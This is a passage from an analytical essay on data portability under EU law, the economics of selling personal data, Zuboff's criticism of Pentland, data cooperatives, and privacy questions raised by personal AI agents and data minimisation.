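Under the 2017 guidelines, data that a company observes in this way also counts as provided, so Anna can take her history with her. The service has also inferred a taste profile from her history, for example that she likes slow songs late at night and skips most jazz. She cannot take this profile with her under Article 20, because the company produced it by analysis, but she can still ask to see it under Article 15, since it is information about her.

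For music this may not matter much, because a competitor given five years of history can build its own profile. It matters more to an eBay seller who depends on their reputation there. Diker Vanberg reads the guidelines as covering the individual ratings that buyers gave but not the average that eBay calculates from them. Borghi takes a similarly broad view of ratings, based on a 2017 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A new site could recalculate the average, though its customers would have to trust ratings from another site. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* also separates raw data from inferred data. It expresses doubt that the EU's rules are adequate and suggests sorting data by its value instead of by whether it is personal.

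The right also covers only data that a company processes automatically, with consent or under a contract, so Anna could not use it for records that the phone company keeps solely to detect fraud. Companies must send data directly to a competitor only where this is "technically feasible". The guidelines suggest open formats such as CSV and JSON where an industry has no format of its own, but two services can both use JSON and still organise a playlist differently. Borghi therefore expects portability to help competition most in markets where companies already process data in a common way.

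Small companies may also struggle with the cost. Diker Vanberg cites an estimate that the whole GDPR would add between €3,000 and €7,200 a year to a small or medium-sized European firm's IT costs, or 16 to 40 per cent of its average IT budget, but the estimate does not give a separate figure for portability. The guidelines do not accept the overall cost of building a system as a reason to refuse a request. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

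Moving data does not delete it either. Borghi calls portability a right to replicate data, since a Facebook user can copy photos to another site and keep the Facebook account. To leave completely, Anna has to request erasure separately. In Pentland's version, removing the data moved and erased it in one step.

### Control without property

The GDPR never describes people as owners of their data. Graef, Husovec and Purtova (2018), in *Data Portability and Data Control*, argue that Article 20 creates a "general-purpose control mechanism" that lets people reuse their data for any purpose. They think this mechanism fits poorly with data protection as a fundamental right and see it as a new tool for stimulating competition and innovation. They cite the legal scholar Orla Lynskey for the opposing view, that portability belongs in data protection law because it gives people more say over their own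 information.

Borghi agrees with Graef and her co-authors that even together, portability and erasure do not give a person a copyright holder's right to exclude everyone else. But the GDPR's duties do follow the data to later holders, as Schwartz had wanted property rights to do. If the phone company passes Anna's records to an advertiser, the advertiser owes her the regulation's duties even though she has no contract with it. People can also sue for compensation.

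Ownership could still add a stronger veto. An owner could refuse the fraud search and other uses that now rest on legitimate interests, or charge for allowing them. If the right extended to inferences, an owner might also claim part of the value of the taste profile. These gains would matter to someone with bargaining power. But the veto would also block uses that protect other people, and Anna could lose the right by selling it. Under the GDPR she can withdraw her consent even if a company paid her for it, whereas a buyer of property would expect to keep it. The low payments in the Trento auctions suggest that many people would sell such a right for little. The GDPR's approach therefore seems safer for most people, though it is less useful to anyone who wants to earn money from their data.

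### Use of the right and later laws

When Diker Vanberg wrote, shortly before the GDPR began to apply, it was unclear whether people would use Article 20 at all. There is still no EU-wide count of requests, because the regulation does not require companies to report them. In its 2020 review of the GDPR, the European Commission found that people were not yet using the right to its full potential. One likely reason is that Article 20 provides a copy of the data at one moment, so Anna's exported listening history is out of date as soon as she plays another song.

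The EU has since passed two laws that address this. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies to very large platforms that the Commission has named "gatekeepers". The first six, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta, have had to comply since March 2024. They must provide free tools for moving data and, on request, continuous and real-time access to it. A YouTube user, for example, can authorise another company to receive their viewing data as they generate it. The act covers data that users provide or generate through their activity, so it still gives them no clear way to obtain a profile that a platform has inferred about them.

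The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars and watches. Users, who may own, rent or lease the product, can obtain both personal and non-personal data and have the manufacturer pass it to a company they choose, such as an independent garage, but not to a gatekeeper. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use the non-personal data, which is closer to Pentland's opt-in than most of the GDPR is. Manufacturers must design products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access the data.

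In late 2026, therefore, Europeans have stronger rights to move their data than Article 20 alone gave them, particularly if the data comes from a gatekeeper or a connected product. A music service outside those categories still only has to meet the GDPR's requirements, and Anna has to make each request herself.

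## From individual owners to data cooperatives and personal AI agents

Anna makes her portability requests alone, and she would also have sold her data alone under Pentland's 2009 proposal. This gives her little bargaining power, because a hospital or an advertiser learns from patterns across many people and can usually do without any one person's data.

### What one person's data is worth

*Modernizing Data Control* (Banerjee, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the value of an individual's data as low and "impossible to capture alone", partly because a company can often get similar data from someone else. *Decentralize the feedback infrastructure!* (Garcia Lopez, 2020) explicitly makes the same objection to the New Deal on Data. Each winner in Trento received about €9, which is consistent with this view.

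A low price would matter less if the loss of privacy were equally small and fell only on the seller. An example with invented figures shows how it can fall on someone else. Anna values a secret at €10 and refuses a company's offer of €6 for it. Ben then sells the company a related record for €1, which exposes 80 per cent of Anna's secret. She loses €8 and is paid nothing. The rest of the secret is worth only €2 to her, so she will accept if the company now offers €3. The company will then have paid €4 in total for a secret that Anna refused to sell for €6.

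Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built a general model of this problem. A platform wants to predict something about each user, such as what they will buy. Each user owns a record that roughly indicates this and also helps to predict the same thing about people who resemble them. The model measures the loss of privacy as "leaked information", the amount by which the data reduces the platform's average squared error in predicting that user. Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform and is a loss of *v* to the user, where *v* is higher for people who care more about privacy. A sale therefore creates value overall only if the average *v* of the people it exposes, weighted by how much information it leaks about each, is below 1.

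The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays each user just enough to sell:

price = *v* × (information leaked if she sells − information leaked if she does not)

The more Ben's record has already revealed about Anna, the smaller this difference becomes. The table applies the formula to two users with the same *v*, assuming a variance of 1 in what the platform is trying to predict. It compares the prices with what the platform would pay if only one of them sold.

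| Correlation between the users | Price for each | Total for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 163% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 89% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |

When the correlation between the two users' data is above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both records than it would for one. At 0.9, it can profitably buy both even if each user values privacy at 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. Both users would be better off if neither sold, but each accepts a low price because the platform can already learn so much about them from the other's record.

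If the people who care most about privacy have data unrelated to anyone else's, the market works efficiently. Otherwise the market can do so much harm that closing it would raise total welfare. In an example with two groups of ten people, fairly small correlations between the groups were enough to cause this much harm. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. The model is theoretical, so it cannot show how common such losses are. But users in the model already own their data and sell it voluntarily, so it directly challenges the idea that ownership protects people.

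One remedy in the article is a mediator that removes anything from Anna's record that would help the platform make predictions about Ben, then passes on the rest. Unlike anonymisation, which hides the person who shares the data, this hides the other people the data describes.

### The case for letting consumers sell

Other economists worry that too few firms get to use data. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the fact that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use it at once without using it up. Records from Tesla's cars could also train Waymo's. But Tesla has a reason to hoard them, because a competitor with them would be more likely to drive it out of business.

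The 2019 working-paper version by Jones and Tonetti has a simple formula for the data available to one firm:

*D* = [*αx* + (1 − *α*)*x̃N*]*Y*

Here *Y* is the data that each firm generates, *N* is the number of firms, *x* is the share of its own data that the firm uses and *x̃* is the share of other firms' data that it can get. The weight *α* reflects how much more useful the firm's own data is. Suppose ten firms generate one unit each and *α* is 0.5. A firm that uses only its own data has 0.5 units. If it can also get half of the others' data, it has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 units, six times as much.

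Consumers have no reason to protect Tesla from Waymo, so if they owned the data they would sell it to both. They would also hold some back to protect their privacy, which a firm that owned the data would not do. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, described in *Consumers should own their data*, consumer ownership often came very close to the best possible outcome and usually did better than ownership by firms. A law that stopped firms from sharing data would protect privacy, but Tonetti told the American Economic Association that it would do so "in a really costly way".

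The result depends on strong assumptions. Consumers in the model cannot commit to selling to only one firm. The model also leaves out two practices that are among the main reasons people want privacy: using data to charge some customers more and using it to refuse insurance to people in poor health. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* adds that the conclusions depend on how the economists define data and rivalry.

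Jones and Tonetti compare ownership of data by consumers with ownership by firms, while Acemoglu and colleagues assume that consumers own their data and study how selling it affects other people. The case for consumer ownership is therefore strongest for data such as a photograph of a mole, which can help train software to diagnose skin cancer and reveals little about anyone but the patient. It is much weaker for data that also describe other people, such as genomes, contact lists and the phone records with which Pentland's proposal began.

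### Zuboff's criticism

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, objects to how companies use such data. She uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for a form of business that collects records of people's behaviour to predict and influence what they do next. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) calls Pentland "something of a high priest" among the researchers who supply the theory behind this form of business. She presents him as the heir of B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who hoped to create a harmonious society by conditioning behaviour.

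Much of Zuboff's evidence comes from Pentland's own experiments. He and his student Nathan Eagle gave 100 students and staff at MIT phones with tracking software. The data let them predict, with up to 90 per cent accuracy, where someone would be and what they would be doing within the hour. In a 2009 study, 22 office workers wore sensor badges for a month, as part of an effort to build machines that could "monitor social communication and provide real-time intervention". She also quotes Pentland's remark that phone data gives "an interesting God's-eye view", and lists Google, Cisco and Verizon among his laboratory's funders.

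The badge study supports Zuboff's claim that Pentland's group wanted to change behaviour as well as observe it. Her comparison with Skinner is more speculative, because she infers it from the research and acknowledges that Pentland never mentions him. Corporate funding is a reason to read the work carefully, but it does not show that the work is wrong. Zuboff's criticism exposes a gap in the 2009 proposal, since a company can pay Anna a fair price for her data and still use it to manipulate her.

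*A New Social Science*, a review of Pentland's book *Social Physics* in Issues in Science and Technology, had already reported a fear that his methods would produce "a kind of hyper-'nudge' society". It pointed to the New Deal on Data as his way of earning the public's trust. Pentland came closest to answering Zuboff in his pandemic-era interview with DDI, though he did not name her. He said there had been a lot of talk about "evil surveillance" after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. He thought this talk "forgot about the good side of data", such as spotting crop failures and exposing corruption.

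He agreed that large national databases were a problem and that individuals lose out when big organisations take control, and he called for "data unions". This proposal partly answers who should hold the data, but does not address when anyone may use it to steer people's behaviour.

### From money to land

Pentland had begun to move toward collective control in early 2019. Pentland, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) wrote a white paper, *Data Cooperatives*, with people from the UNI Global Union federation and MIT's credit union. They asked why so few organisations controlled a resource as powerful as data. That May, in a longer paper of the same name, Hardjono and Pentland (2019) called for a move away from an "individualized asset-based understanding of data control". That phrase fairly describes the approach the World Economic Forum had taken in 2011 with Pentland's help.

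The change is clearest in the July 2020 slides *Building a Trustworthy Economy*, in which Pentland (2020) listed three ways data differs from other means of production. It is "only valuable in aggregate", its value depends on context, and people should "sell control, not possession". He summed this up as "More like land than money". The slides do not explain the comparison, but it seems apt in some respects. The value of a plot depends on what surrounds it, and its owner can let somebody farm it without giving it up. The comparison fits less well for a call record, which has two subjects and can be copied any number of times, whereas a plot has one boundary and one title.

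In the Deloitte interview *New models for building digital trust*, he came closer to addressing the problem of the two subjects when he said that data is "mutually created".

Even so, Pentland kept individual ownership. In the May 2019 paper, each member of a cooperative has "unambiguous legal ownership" of copies of their data, a firmer legal claim than he made in 2012. But his view of how people would benefit changed. In 2009 he suggested that they might give up data for money or services. Hardjono and Pentland say a cooperative's goal is to learn from its members' data and bargain on their behalf, not to "monetize" the data.

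### How a data cooperative would work

A data cooperative is an organisation owned by its members that manages their data for them. It would be legally obliged to put their interests first, which is known as a fiduciary duty. Hardjono and Pentland took as their model credit unions, non-profit financial institutions that are owned by their customers and have almost 100 million members in the United States. Many credit unions already share software, so the researchers thought a system built for some could spread quickly to others.

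One of their examples concerns ride-hailing drivers, who find it hard to compare their pay. If Anna became a driver and joined a cooperative, it would work roughly like this:

1. Anna and the other members agree on the rules and elect the leadership.
2. She collects copies of her trip and payment records in a personal data store, which the cooperative can host. She can remove data or suspend access at any time.
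3. Someone proposes a question, such as how pay per kilometre differs between parts of the city. The cooperative checks the algorithm for bias and privacy risks, explains it in plain language and asks Anna's permission to run it.
4. The algorithm runs inside the members' stores, as in Pentland's OPAL project, and normally returns only a combined answer.
5. If drivers in one district earn less for similar trips, the cooperative can use this in negotiations.

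A cooperative's size can also help its members in other disputes. Pentland told MIT Sloan that hospitals often make it difficult for patients to get their records, but would find it harder to avoid a request from a cooperative for 10,000 records.

The cooperative could also vouch for individual members. If Anna applied for a car loan, it could analyse five years of her income and spending and send the lender a signed statement, valid for a short time and only for that loan. Credit bureaus such as Equifax do this job now. But a lender might hesitate to trust the statement, because Anna could have removed her worst months from the store before the cooperative ran the analysis.

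A cooperative could help with the problem in the earlier example if Anna and Ben both belonged to it. Selling Ben's record for €1 would cost Anna €8, so a cooperative that considered both their interests would refuse the offer. But members control their own copies, and Ben could still sell his elsewhere. To stop him, the cooperative would need a rule that limits the ownership it promises him. Pentland told BRINK News that people could easily belong to six cooperatives for different kinds of data. That would make it harder for any one cooperative to take account of everything a sale reveals.

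A data cooperative has less bargaining power than a trade union. Striking workers withdraw their labour, but a ride-hailing company whose drivers withhold their copies of trip data still has its own records of every trip. The cooperative's main advantage is that it can show members and regulators a pattern that only the company could see before.

A data cooperative would not fully satisfy Zuboff either. Hardjono and Pentland suggest that a cooperative might find that some members were neglecting their health and respond by "intervening" or negotiating discounts at sports facilities. Members could at least vote out leaders who went too far, which Google's users cannot do.

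### Cooperatives in practice

A few such organisations exist, mostly in health. Public Seminar's *Data Cooperatives for Pandemic Times* describes MIDATA, which began in 2015 and lets people store their health data and control access to it. It also lists Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017 to give researchers access to health data on terms that citizens set, and Driver's Seat, a cooperative for ride-hailing drivers much like the one in Hardjono and Pentland's example.

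These organisations show that people can set up a data cooperative, but there is little public evidence that one has changed how a large company treats its members' data. None is known to have nearly as many members as the credit unions. When MIT Sloan wrote about the idea, several American states had asked credit unions to look into it, but it had not yet become established. Pentland's explanation was that "credit unions are conservative". He believed the software and the law were ready and only a couple of examples were missing.

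Pentland was still promoting the model in 2023, when he co-authored *Unlocking the Power of Digital Commons* with Bühler, Calzada and others. A 2025 review, also titled *Data Cooperatives*, identified coordination, scale and keeping members engaged as the main challenges. These are hard to solve together because a cooperative needs many members before it can offer them much, and members who receive little have little reason to take part.

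Projects that give people individual data stores have had similar trouble. Garcia Lopez reports that Solid, a personal data store project led by the Web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, has had very limited success. People have little incentive to leave a service that all their contacts use.

### Loyal agents and portable memory

Pentland has since applied the idea of a fiduciary to artificial intelligence. A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing prices, booking a journey or answering messages. He has worked with researchers at Stanford and Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, on "loyal agents", which must act in their users' interests. In his 2025 book *Shared Wisdom*, about how communities learn and make decisions together, he continues to shift his focus from individuals to groups.

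If Anna asks an agent to find her a pair of headphones, a loyal agent would recommend the best pair for her even if its developer would earn a commission from a shop selling a different pair. Software cannot owe a legal duty, so the duty would have to fall on the company that provides the agent. That company would need to disclose who pays it, and Anna would need a remedy if it put their interests ahead of hers.

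An agent could also handle some of the tedious work of exercising data rights, such as requesting copies, comparing terms and withdrawing consent. To do this well, it would need to know a great deal about its user. As the headline of the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) suggests, an agent becomes more useful as its user gives up more privacy. A duty of loyalty restricts what a company does with the data, but puts no clear limit on how much it collects.

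Anna's freedom to leave also depends on whether she can take the assistant's memory with her, that is, the notes it keeps about her between conversations. She often can, at least in part. Some providers, including Anthropic, let users import memories as text, so she can ask her old assistant to write down what it remembers and paste this into the new one. A language model can read ordinary prose, so the two assistants do not need to organise their notes in the same way, as two music services would to transfer a playlist.

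Her legal right is narrower. Article 20 of the GDPR covers what she told the assistant, such as that she is vegetarian, but probably not what it inferred from her questions, such as that she is anxious about money. The notes may also include things about Ben that he never agreed to share with either company.

PYMNTS's *MIT Researchers Say Privacy Rules Will Shape AI Competition* (2026), based on an interview with Catherine Tucker and Rozhina Ghanavi of MIT, raises two further difficulties. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, it is unclear what a model retains from its training, and agents need rules for when their access to an account ends.

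### Collecting less

In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, Frischmann and Schneier (2026) call for a law that would let AI companies collect and use only the data strictly necessary for a task the user has specified and authorised. To collect or use more, companies would need "demonstrably informed consent", and a few clicks on a notice would not count.

They argue that agents worsen the weaknesses of ordinary consent. An agent works unsupervised, keeps information from one task to the next and passes work to other agents, so its user can hardly foresee where the data will go. Their example is Instinct, a personal agent with access to people's accounts, messages and even keystrokes. Law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on narrow permissions when they use agents, but consumers have to accept blanket terms. Holding less data also reduces the amount that thieves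 can steal from a company.

This approach does not rely on Anna to read terms, set a price or join anything. It may make agents less convenient, since telling one to "organise my holiday" does not specify which of her messages it needs, and she might have to approve each step. Frischmann and Schneier welcome some of that friction because it keeps agents within the tasks people have given them. Under their rule, an agent's long-term memory would be harder to justify unless Anna had asked for it.

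Minimisation also conflicts with the other half of the New Deal on Data. A record that nobody collects cannot help to detect an epidemic, and the losses that concern Jones and Tonetti would grow. Hardjono and Pentland had cited the GDPR's data minimisation requirement in support of their cooperative, on the grounds that its data never leaves the store. Keeping data in the store limits copying, but the store could still hold a record of everything Anna does, and Frischmann and Schneier want companies to gather less in the first place.

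Their rule seems the better default for personal agents, because an individual has little chance of checking what an agent does with her data. But it would not fully solve the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Ben could give fully informed consent to the sale of his record, and Anna would still lose her €8. Protecting her would also require limiting what companies may infer about people who have not consented.
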